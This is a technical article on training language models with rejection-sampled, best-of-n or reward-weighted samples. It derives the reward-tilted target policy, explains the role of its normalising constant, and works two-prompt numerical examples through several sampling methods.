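# Fine-Tuning on Filtered or Reward-Weighted Samples Without Computing the Normalising Constant

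## The reward-tilted target and its normalising constant

Fine-tuning on filtered or reward-weighted samples improves a language model using its own outputs. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a scoring function assigns each response a number, the reward. The developer then trains the model by ordinary supervised learning, either on the high-reward responses alone or on all of them with larger weights for the better ones. The reward may come from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a unit test for code. Examples of this approach include rejection sampling, best-of-n distillation and reward- or advantage-weighted regression. The main alternative is reinforcement learning with algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which generate fresh responses throughout training and therefore take more compute to run.

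A single formula describes the policy (the model seen as a distribution over responses) that most of these methods approximate, closely or loosely. The probability of each response is its probability under the original model, multiplied by an exponential function of its reward and divided by a constant so that the probabilities sum to 1. The constant differs from prompt to prompt, and for text nobody can compute it by direct summation. The sample-based methods all train without it, and much of the difference between them is in what they use instead.

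### The objective and its solution

Write π(y|x) for the probability that a policy π gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference policy, the model before this stage of training. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference policy, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two distributions agree. Without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if that score came from an error in the reward function. The temperature β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β favours high reward more strongly.

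Practitioners do not always include the penalty explicitly. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, still defend the objective as a model of practice. They argue that training starts from the reference policy and rarely runs to convergence, so the trained policy usually stays close to the reference in KL. That seems a fair approximation, but it leaves the effective β of such a run unspecified.

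The objective has an exact solution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, writes out the derivation step by step. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so add a term λ(1 − Σ_y π(y|x)) to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β − λ = 0

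and solving for the probability gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(−(λ + β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every response. Its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1, which forces it to equal 1/Z(x). The result is the tilted target,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The multiplier is therefore λ = β log Z(x) − β, where Z(x) is the normaliser, also known as the partition function. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) contains the same derivation for general reinforcement learning, with one multiplier per environment state instead of one per prompt. The solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave, a point also made in the proof in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026).

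*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) replaces the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 with an equivalent condition that the ratio of the new policy to the sampling policy must average 1 over responses from the sampling policy. For the tilted target, with the reference policy as sampler, this ratio is exp(r/β)/Z(x). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses, so dividing by it makes the ratio average 1.

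Substituting the solution back into the objective produces an identity that Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use to pass from reinforcement learning to distillation:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The KL term is never negative, so the highest objective value any policy can reach on this prompt is β log Z(x), the soft value V*(x). This value lies between the average reward of the reference policy, which it approaches as β grows, and the highest available reward, which it approaches as β shrinks. Replacing Z(x) with V*(x) gives the target as π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − V*(x))/β). In this form, the normaliser is a baseline subtracted from the reward before exponentiating.

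The formula gives probability zero to any response that the reference policy never produces, however high its reward. It also implies that, for two responses to the same prompt, the ratio of target probabilities is the reference ratio times the exponential of their reward difference divided by β, so two responses with equal reward keep the relative frequency they had under the reference policy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues rely on this second property when they compare ideal reinforcement learning with a self-distillation method that amplifies whichever correct answer was already common.

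In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) describe the tilt as the solution of the objective behind both PPO-based training on human feedback and direct preference optimisation. Their β is the reciprocal of the β above, so a larger value tilts the target more strongly towards high reward. Papers differ on this convention, which makes it easy to read a result backwards.

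### Two prompts in numbers

The following example applies to every method. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The reference policy answers prompt A correctly 80% of the time and prompt B 10% of the time. The value of β is 0.5.

A correct response then has an exponentiated reward of e² ≈ 7.39 and an incorrect one has e⁰ = 1. The normaliser is the average of these over reference responses: 0.8 × 7.39 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.11 for prompt A, and 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64 for prompt B. For any pass/fail reward, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give the success rate of the target as pa / [1 + p(a − 1)], where p is the success rate of the reference policy and a = exp(1/β). (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that a program can check.)

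| Quantity | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the reference policy | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Normaliser Z | 6.11 | 1.64 |
| Soft value β log Z | 0.905 | 0.247 |
| Success rate of the tilted target | 0.967 | 0.451 |
| KL divergence of the target from the reference policy | 0.124 | 0.408 |

The tilt multiplies the odds of success by 7.39 on both prompts, raising them from 4 to about 30 on prompt A and from 1/9 to 0.82 on prompt B. The optimal policy still fails more than half the time on prompt B, because at β = 0.5 any further increase in its success rate would raise the KL penalty by more than the reward. For prompt B to reach the success rate that prompt A has under this target, β would have to fall to about 0.18.

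We can check the soft values against the other rows. On prompt B, the target's average reward is 0.451 and its penalty is 0.5 × 0.408 = 0.204, which leaves 0.247.

### Why the sum is out of reach for text

The formula for Z(x) has one term for every possible response. There are |V|^T possible responses of T tokens (words or word pieces) from a vocabulary of size |V|. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), which multiplies a language model by an exponential score in the same way, uses a vocabulary of 50,096 and continuations of 40 tokens, or a couple of sentences, which gives roughly 10^188 terms.

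A sum this long can still be computed if it has the right structure. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) treats the case where the reference model picks each token based only on the previous one and the reward is a sum of contributions from adjacent pairs of tokens. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the tilted probability splits into one factor per step, and repeated multiplication by a single matrix gives the normaliser exactly. The first assumption fails for real language models, which condition on all the preceding text, and the second usually fails because the reward scores the finished response as a whole.

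The remaining option is to estimate Z(x). Since it is an average over reference responses, one can sample some responses, exponentiate their rewards and take the mean. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z(x) therefore depends only on the distribution of the reference rewards, and is its moment generating function at 1/β. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the shape of that distribution. For standard normal rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate needs about 10^40 samples. The average is dominated by rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which the reference policy practically never produces.

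The normaliser is much easier to compute for pass/fail rewards, because Z = 1 + p(a − 1) and only the success rate p needs to be known. Z(x) is usually called "intractable" in this literature, which is correct for the sum over responses, but how hard it is to compute in practice varies widely.

### Pairs cancel the constant, single responses keep it

Taking logarithms of the target and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

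r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt removes it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a training loss based on this cancellation. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Replacing each reward with the expression above leaves a loss that contains only the two log-probability ratios. Training requires pairs of responses with a preference label, but it does not require computing Z(x).

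A loss on single responses cannot cancel log Z(x) by subtracting one response's equation from another's. Suppose the trainer fits β log(π_θ/π_ref) for each response by regression, where π_θ is the model in training with parameters θ. The correct regression target is r − β log Z(x). In the example, the target for a correct response is 0.095 on prompt A and 0.753 on prompt B, and the target for an incorrect response is −0.905 on A and −0.247 on B. The correct and incorrect targets differ by exactly 1 on both prompts, so a pairwise loss uses the same target difference for both. A single-response loss with the wrong constant would train the model toward the wrong probabilities on at least one prompt.

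Matrenok and colleagues argue, however, that the difference between two scores carries less information than the scores themselves. Even when both responses in a pair are better than what the model currently writes, a pairwise loss can lower the probability of one of them. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use pairs, because each term in its loss contains the log-probability of only one response, so the normaliser matters to every method in this family.

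### The exact loss

Suppose first that someone could supply responses drawn from π*. Training on them by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters θ that give those responses the highest average log-probability. This minimises

KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ_y π*(y|x) log π*(y|x) − Σ_y π*(y|x) log π_θ(y|x)

because the first sum does not involve θ. Fitting a model in this way is a forward-KL projection: out of all the policies that the model can represent, it selects the one closest to the target, with the target in the first position of the divergence.

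The available responses come from the reference policy instead. To make them stand in for draws from the target, multiply each one's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the reference policy. The reference probabilities cancel in this ratio, and what remains is exp(r/β)/Z(x). Averaged over prompts, the loss is

L(θ) = E_x E_{y∼π_ref}[ −(exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)) log π_θ(y|x) ]

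Shu and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the average of KL(π* ‖ π_θ) over prompts. The loss is supervised, so the trainer can generate and score the responses once and store them, and no gradient has to pass through the sampling. Z(x) is the only quantity in the loss that the trainer does not have.

In the example, a correct response to prompt A has a weight of 1.21 and an incorrect one has a weight of 0.16. For prompt B, the weights are 4.51 and 0.61. With 100 reference responses to each prompt, the 80 correct ones on prompt A have a total weight of 96.7, and the 10 correct ones on prompt B have a total weight of 45.1. All the weights sum to 100 on each prompt, so the target's success rates are 96.7% and 45.1%, and the two prompts have equal weight in training.

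Shu and colleagues also cover any non-negative weight w(x,y) and any sampler. Up to a term that does not involve θ, the loss averages, over prompts, the product of the prompt's mean weight and the forward KL from a target proportional to the sampler's probability times w. The relative sizes of the weights within a prompt therefore determine which distribution the model learns to imitate there, and their mean, the prompt weight, determines how much that prompt counts relative to others.

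When responses are sampled from the reference policy π_ref, training fits the tilted target only if the weights are proportional to exp(r/β) within each prompt. If the responses come from some other policy q, each weight also needs a factor of π_ref/q. Without that factor, training fits a tilted version of q.

This separation exposes a gap in a common argument. Fan proves that reward-weighted fine-tuning is a forward-KL projection by fixing a prompt and dropping Z(x), since it does not depend on θ. That is correct for one prompt, but the practical loss sums over many prompts, and dropping Z(x) there weights each prompt by Z(x). The target within each prompt is still right, so a model flexible enough to fit every prompt perfectly would reach the same solution. Real models share parameters across prompts and must trade off fit between them, so the weights affect the result.

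Reinforcement learning on the same objective minimises the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), by the identity for J(π). This divergence averages over the model's own responses. If the model can represent the target exactly, minimising either KL recovers it. Otherwise, the two give different results. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the forward KL becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to something the target produces, so the fitted model spreads out to cover everything the target produces. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), this can put some probability on poor responses, whereas minimising the reverse KL tends to concentrate the model on a few good responses and lose the rest. A low weighted loss therefore does not guarantee a high J(π), and Shu and colleagues need the extra assumption that the fitted policy is already close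 to the target to connect the two.

There are three ways to train on samples without knowing Z(x). The first is to sample from the tilted target itself, using an acceptance test that requires only probability ratios. The second is to sample from a different distribution whose normalising constant is known in advance, as best-of-n selection does. The third is to weight reference samples by exp(r/β) and omit the constant, which gives prompts unequal weight.

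## Rejection sampling and resampling from the tilted target

Maximum-likelihood training on draws from the tilted target needs neither weights nor a normalising constant. These draws are hard to obtain because only the reference policy can be sampled directly. Rejection sampling turns draws from the reference policy into exact draws from the target. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) traces the method to John von Neumann in 1951 and proves that his sampler remains essentially optimal when a small error is acceptable.

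### The acceptance test

Let r_max be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can receive. The sampler works as follows:

1. Draw a response y from the reference policy and compute its reward.
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If u is below exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β), accept y. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

A response with the highest reward always passes. One whose reward is lower by β passes 37% of the time.

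The proof takes two lines. In any one round, the probability of drawing y and accepting it is π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β). Summing over all responses gives the probability that the round ends in an acceptance:

acceptance rate = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β) = Z(x) exp(−r_max/β)

Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels the factor exp(−r_max/β) and gives the distribution of an accepted response, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), which is the tilted target. The rounds are independent, so the number of earlier rejections does not affect this distribution.

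Because of this cancellation, any upper bound on the reward can replace r_max, since the bound only has to keep the acceptance probability from exceeding 1. A loose bound b leaves the distribution correct but multiplies the number of draws by exp((b − r_max)/β). In the example, using b = 2 when the true maximum is 1 would require 7.39 times as many draws. The sampler does not use the probability of a response under either policy, so it also works with a model that returns only text.

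### The normaliser as a sampling cost

The trainer no longer has to compute Z(x), but Z(x) still determines how long the sampler runs. The expected number of draws per accepted response is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x), or equivalently exp((r_max − V*(x))/β), where V*(x) is the soft value. Prompts whose soft value is far below the maximum reward therefore need many draws.

In the example, the sampler accepts every correct response and accepts incorrect ones with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The acceptance rate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.827 on prompt A and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.222 on prompt B, so an accepted response takes on average 1.2 draws on A and 4.5 on B. From 100 draws on prompt B, the sampler accepts on average 10 correct responses and about 12 incorrect ones, which matches the target's 45% success rate. If the trainer draws equally from both prompts and keeps every accepted response, prompt A supplies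 3.7 times as many examples as prompt B. Filtered fine-tuning has the same weighting problem. Collecting a fixed number of accepted responses per prompt avoids it.

With a pass/fail reward, correct responses are still accepted however small β becomes, so the acceptance rate never falls below the reference success rate and prompt B never needs more than 10 draws on average. Graded rewards provide no such limit if the best responses are very rare. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which applies the acceptance test at every step of generation, concludes that a low temperature makes rejection sampling computationally infeasible. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with β = 0.1 in which a typical response scores 1 below the best one, so the acceptance rate is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

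Long responses can also require a lot of computation. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that a sampler with no guidance before the final reward can need a number of operations exponential in the number of reasoning steps. They show that a sufficiently accurate score for partial solutions reduces this to a polynomial number, but obtaining that score requires training an extra model.

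Even so, sampling from the target is much easier than estimating its normaliser. When the ratio of target to reference probability is bounded, *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) finds that a sample accurate to within ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) draws, while an estimate of Z takes on the order of 1/ε². On prompt B, estimating Z with a standard error of 1% takes about 13,700 draws, while the finite-budget version of the sampler described next takes at most 16 to bring the success rate of its output within one percentage point of the target's.

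### An unknown maximum and a finite budget

The exact algorithm assumes a known upper bound on the weight and no limit on the number of draws. Some problems supply the bound, as when rewards are pass/fail. Dandapanthula and colleagues construct a target whose bound is also known in advance. They want experts to label outputs on which an automated judge may be wrong, so they sample from a distribution that gives extra weight to a model's rarer outputs, with the weight kept between 1 and a fixed maximum. They use exact rejection sampling for clinical notes and suggest fine-tuning a sampler instead when the maximum is large.

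A learned reward model often has no known maximum. If the trainer guesses a bound b that is too low, the acceptance formula exceeds 1 for some responses, and the natural fix is to cap it at 1. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) studies this procedure under the name quasi-rejection sampling. The output no longer follows the target, but a lower b makes acceptance more frequent, so the choice of b trades accuracy for speed.

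For a reward-tilted target, the capped probability equals exp((min(r, b) − b)/β), so this error amounts to sampling exactly from the target for a reward clipped at b. The sampler accepts all responses that score above b with equal probability. With b = 0.5 on prompt B, the success rate of accepted responses falls from 0.451 to 0.232, and the number of draws needed per accepted response falls from 4.5 to 2.3.

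Another option is to estimate Z first. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a sampler that averages the exponentiated rewards of an initial batch and uses the average to set the acceptance threshold. The sampler still needs a bound M on the ratio of target to reference probability. It makes at most 8M log(4/δ) + 1 draws in total, where δ is the tolerated error. With δ = 0.01 and the smallest valid M, which equals the expected number of draws per acceptance, this limit is 59 draws for prompt A and 217 for prompt B.

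With a finite budget, every draw for a prompt may be rejected. If the trainer drops such prompts, the accepted responses still follow the target exactly, but hard prompts disappear from the training set more often than easy ones. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) keeps every prompt by returning one fresh draw from the reference policy after N rejections. The output is then a mixture of the target and the reference policy. On prompt B, the chance of N consecutive rejections is 0.778^N, so the error shrinks geometrically as N grows. With this fallback, the success rate is 0.286 for N = 3 and 0.443 for N = 15.

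The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Zhu and Lu use as a correction step, needs neither the normaliser nor the bound. It keeps a current response and repeatedly proposes a replacement. If the proposals come from the reference policy, the algorithm accepts a new response y′ in place of y with probability min(1, exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/β)), which depends on the rewards only through their difference. On prompt B, starting from one reference draw and making three proposals gives a success rate of 0.286, the same as three tries and a fallback, without requiring r_max. However, successive responses from one chain are correlated and often identical, so a varied training set needs many separate chains.

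### Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced RSO, a language-model training method that uses the acceptance test to choose responses for preference pairs. They argue that a model of the optimal policy is best fitted to pairs drawn from that policy, whereas DPO usually trains on pairs from other models.

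Their reward comes from a model that estimates how likely one response is to be preferred to another. They compare each response with a baseline response and take the log-odds of winning as its reward. Log-odds have no upper limit, so RSO has to estimate the maximum. For each prompt, it proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 64 candidate responses and score them.
2. Set r_max to the highest reward among the candidates still in the pool.
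3. Accept each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β) and remove the accepted ones from the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are eight accepted responses.

The reward model then labels pairs of the accepted responses, and the policy trains on those pairs with a DPO-style loss. As β → ∞, RSO accepts every candidate and reduces to ordinary sampling. As β → 0, it accepts only the highest-scoring candidate in each round, so it selects the top eight of 64. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β if the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one otherwise.

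The RSO experiments used a 770-million-parameter policy and an 11-billion-parameter reward model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding helpfully in dialogue. The table compares three sources of preference pairs under the same DPO loss. It gives each one's win rate against the reference texts, as judged by a separate reward model.

| Source of the training pairs | Summaries | Dialogue |
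|---|---|---|
| Existing human preference data | 76.1% | 36.1% |
| Reference-policy samples, labelled by the reward model | 78.1% | 58.7% |
| RSO samples, labelled by the reward model | 82.2% | 59.2% |

The acceptance test accounts for most of the gain on summaries but adds half a point on dialogue, where nearly all the gain comes from replacing the human data with newly labelled samples from the model itself. Human raters saw a larger difference on dialogue, choosing the RSO model's response 31% of the time, compared with 22% for the model trained on reference samples and 15% for the one trained on human data.

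Liu and colleagues also tested β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the summaries. The highest win rate, judged by the same reward model that had selected the responses, came at 0.5. Greedy selection (β = 0) therefore did worse even on the reward it was maximising, so exploitation of errors in the reward model can't explain the result. A possible reason is that the top eight responses have similar scores, so pairs of them provide little contrast for training. All the RSO runs used pairwise losses, so the experiment doesn't show how well plain supervised training on the accepted responses would work.

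RSO only approximates draws from the tilted target. First, Liu and colleagues generate the candidates at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and restrict each token to the 40 most likely options, so the accepted responses approximate a tilted version of this narrower distribution rather than of the reference policy. Second, the best of 64 candidates may score well below the best possible response. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a pool of 64 contains no correct response in 53% of cases. The estimated maximum reward is then 0, and every incorrect response is accepted.

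The third reason is the fixed quota of eight. For prompt B with β = 0.1, more than 99.9% of responses from the target are correct. A typical pool has six correct responses, and the first round accepts all six and almost certainly nothing else. The maximum reward among the remaining candidates is then 0, so incorrect responses are accepted with certainty and fill the last two places. The selected set is 75% correct. Liu and colleagues' guarantee applies only in the limit of infinitely many candidates.

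Xiong and colleagues identify the same weakness. When the pool and quota are fixed and the acceptance rate is low, the selected responses may not resemble the target. They propose approaching the target through a sequence of intermediate distributions with decreasing β. In their example, 11 steps raise the acceptance rate from exp(−10) to about 40% per step. This improvement depends on having a model that already samples from the previous distribution, because passing one pool through 11 successive tests would leave as few responses as a single strict test.

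In their experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the average reward from a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model was 2.15 for DPO, 2.25 for RSO and 2.59 for the multi-step version. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, the multi-step version beat DPO 37 times, lost 24 times and tied 39 times. These results fit the diagnosis, but the multi-step version also generates new data at each stage, which could help by itself.

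### Soft best-of-n

RSO's estimated maximum suggests a simpler procedure. Suppose the sampler picks a candidate at random from a pool of n, applies the acceptance test with the pool's own maximum, and puts the candidate back if it fails. The first candidate to pass is then any given member of the pool with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The same result comes from a single weighted choice, with no rejections and no maximum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this method. It draws y_1, …, y_n from the reference policy and returns y_i with probability

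exp(r(x,y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

The denominator, divided by n, is the sample estimate of Z(x). Statisticians call these self-normalised importance weights. Any constant multiplying all the exponentials cancels, so the procedure needs no bound on the reward.

Estimating Z from the batch introduces a bias, because each response contributes to its own denominator. A high-reward response raises the estimate in every batch that contains it, which reduces its chance of selection. When n = 1, the only response has weight 1 whatever its reward, so the output is a sample from the reference policy, and training on it gives no learning signal.

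With n = 4 on prompt B, the outcome depends on the number of correct responses in the batch:

| Correct responses among four | Probability of this batch | Chance of selecting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.881 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.004 | 0.96 or more |

The expected success rate is 0.254, compared with 0.451 under the target. Most of the shortfall comes from the first row, the two thirds of batches that contain no correct response. Even a rule that always picked a correct response when one was available would reach only 0.344. For prompt A, the rate is 0.955, close to the target of 0.967. Adding prompts does not reduce the bias, which depends on the number of draws per prompt. A million prompts like B, with four draws each, would still produce a training set that is about 25% correct. The same bias affects training losses that use self-normalised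 weights instead of selecting a single response.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling* proves that the output converges to the target as n grows. The KL divergence of the target from the output is at most log(1 + CV²/n), where CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) under the reference policy divided by its mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the relative shortfall in average reward is at most M/(M + n), with M = exp(1/β)/Z(x) − 1. If the highest reward is 1, then M + 1 is the expected number of draws per acceptance in exact rejection sampling. Since n has to be large compared with that number, the normaliser determines how many samples are needed here too. For prompt B at n = 4, the bound on the shortfall is 47% and the actual shortfall is 44%.

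The paper also argues that the KL divergence cannot shrink faster than 1/n, but the pass/fail reward it offers as proof contradicts this. On prompt B the divergence is 0.091 at n = 4, 0.029 at n = 8 and 0.008 at n = 16, so it approaches a rate of 1/n². The derivation omits a variance term of order 1/n. The upper bound remains valid, and the gap in success rate does shrink as 1/n. For large n this gap is about 0.97/n on prompt B, so coming within one percentage point of the target takes nearly 100 draws.

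Rejection sampling uses its draws more efficiently if r_max is known. The next table gives success rates on prompt B for the same maximum number of draws. Rejection sampling returns its last draw if it has accepted none of the earlier ones.

| Maximum draws | Soft best-of-n | Rejection sampling with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.254 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| 16 | 0.389 | 0.443 |

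Soft best-of-n makes up for this with convenience. All n draws can run in parallel, and every prompt yields exactly one response.

It also errs in the cautious direction. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that for every n the output's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the target's. On prompt B with n = 4, the divergence is 0.097, against 0.408 for the target. A trainer who sets β = 0.5 and draws four responses therefore shifts the policy much less than that β implies.

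Phan and colleagues also monitor the output's divergence from the reference policy without knowing Z, by subtracting the entropy of the n weights from log n and averaging over many batches. This average is never below the output's true divergence, and it exceeds the target's divergence by at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. That margin is wide compared with the divergences in the example, though their numerical search suggests that the largest excess is nearer 0.15.

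### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Papers on language models often use "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, best-of-n, which generates N responses and keeps the one, or the few, with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues point out this usage in Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants and in Meta's Llama 2 report. Xiong and colleagues also note that the term usually means best-of-n for language models, and they list "rejection sampling fine-tuning" as another name for repeatedly training on the highest-scoring responses.

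Statistical rejection sampling differs from best-of-n in using a temperature and a random acceptance step. It sometimes accepts a mediocre response and rejects a better one, which is necessary to reproduce the target's proportions. Best-of-n always keeps the highest-scoring response, and its only setting is n. It does not guarantee exact draws from the tilted target.

The two usages nearly coincide when the reward is pass/fail and the trainer keeps every correct response. This filter is exact rejection sampling in the limit β → 0, where incorrect responses are never accepted and the target becomes the reference policy restricted to correct responses.

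## Best-of-n selection compared with exponential tilting

Because best-of-n uses rewards only to rank the candidates, its output distribution is easy to write down, including the normalising constant.

### The distribution of the selected response

Let u(x,y) be the quantile reward of a response, the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Suppose for now that ties never occur. The quantile reward of a random reference response is then uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt and the reward scale. The selected response has a quantile reward of at most t only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability t^n. Differentiating gives a density of n t^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for the reference policy. The distribution of the selected response is therefore

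π_n(y|x) = n u(x,y)^(n−1) π_ref(y|x)

Best-of-n selection with n = 4 makes the best possible response four times as likely as under the reference policy. The median response becomes half as likely, and a response at the tenth percentile becomes 0.004 times as likely.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this formula to place best-of-n in the same family as the tilted target, since both multiply the reference policy by an increasing function of the reward. The link is closer than that. Because u^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) log u), best-of-n is itself a tilted target:

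π_n(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(log u(x,y) / β) / Z, with β = 1/(n−1) and Z = 1/n

The reward here is log u, where u is the quantile. The normaliser is the average of u^(n−1) over uniform u, which is 1/n for every prompt, so the trainer knows it before drawing any responses. Because log u is at most 0, exact rejection sampling for this target can accept each draw with probability u^(n−1), which makes its acceptance rate 1/n as well. It therefore needs n draws on average, the same number that best-of-n uses, but best-of-n doesn't require computing u.

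Moving from the 1st to the 2nd percentile raises log u by 0.69, but moving from the 98th to the 99th raises it by only 0.01. Best-of-n therefore works mainly by avoiding poor responses, and does little to distinguish good responses from excellent ones.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, for untied rewards and n of at least 2, best-of-n also coincides exactly with a tilt of the raw reward if and only if the reward has the form b + β(n−1) log u for some constant b. The gap between the maximum reward b and the reward of a random response then follows an exponential distribution. There is no particular reason to expect such scores from a learned reward model. With this reward and d equally likely responses instead of a continuum, the divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions is about n/(8(n−2)d²), or 0.000025 for n = 4 and d = 100.

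### KL divergence, win rate and ties

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) over selected responses. The average of log u under the density n u^(n−1) is −1/n, which gives

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n−1)/n

The win rate is the probability that a selected response beats a fresh response from the reference policy. It equals the average of u over selected responses. This average is n/(n+1), because the fresh response is the best of n + 1 independent draws with probability 1/(n+1). For n = 4, the KL divergence is 0.636 and the win rate is 0.800.

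*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula, which many papers report as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses with different rewards. The divergence in that case never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence. To show this, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per reward level, in increasing order, with each segment's length equal to that level's probability under the reference policy. The segment containing a uniform random number then gives the reward of a sample from the reference policy, and the segment containing the largest of n such numbers gives the reward of the best-of-n winner. The distribution of the largest number has a KL divergence of exactly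 log n − (n−1)/n from the uniform distribution. Keeping only the segment discards information, which cannot increase a KL divergence.

The same construction gives the exact probability that the winner has a particular reward, F^n − G^n, where F is the probability that a reference response scores no higher than that reward and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For a correct response under a pass/fail reward, F = 1 and G = 1 − p, so the success rate is 1 − (1−p)^n. With n = 4 in the example, this is 0.998 on prompt A and 0.344 on prompt B. The KL divergences are 0.213 and 0.217, about a third of what the formula gives. The win rates, counting a tie as half a win, are 0.599 and 0.622. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate also has an upper bound, n/(n+1).

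When every response has a distinct reward, the error in the KL formula is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. This error is negligible for long free-form answers. For a short factual question such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues find that the formula clearly overstates the divergence even at n ≈ 20, because the same answer keeps coming up. Pass/fail rewards cause a large error even when each response is very rare, since thousands of different responses share one score. In both cases the true divergence is smaller than published plots of reward against KL show, so the tradeoff between reward and KL for best-of-n is at least as good as reported.

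### A tilt on the quantile reward at equal KL

Gui and colleagues ask which policy achieves the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average of u, so this is the usual KL-penalised problem with u as the reward. The solution is a tilted target with probabilities proportional to π_ref exp(cu), where c corresponds to 1/β. When rewards have no ties, the normaliser is (e^c − 1)/c, which is again the same for every prompt. The next table compares this policy with best-of-n at equal KL.

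| n | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Win rate of the tilt on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The difference at n = 16 is about 0.0001. Gui and colleagues therefore call best-of-n "essentially" optimal, which is fair for the quantity they measure.

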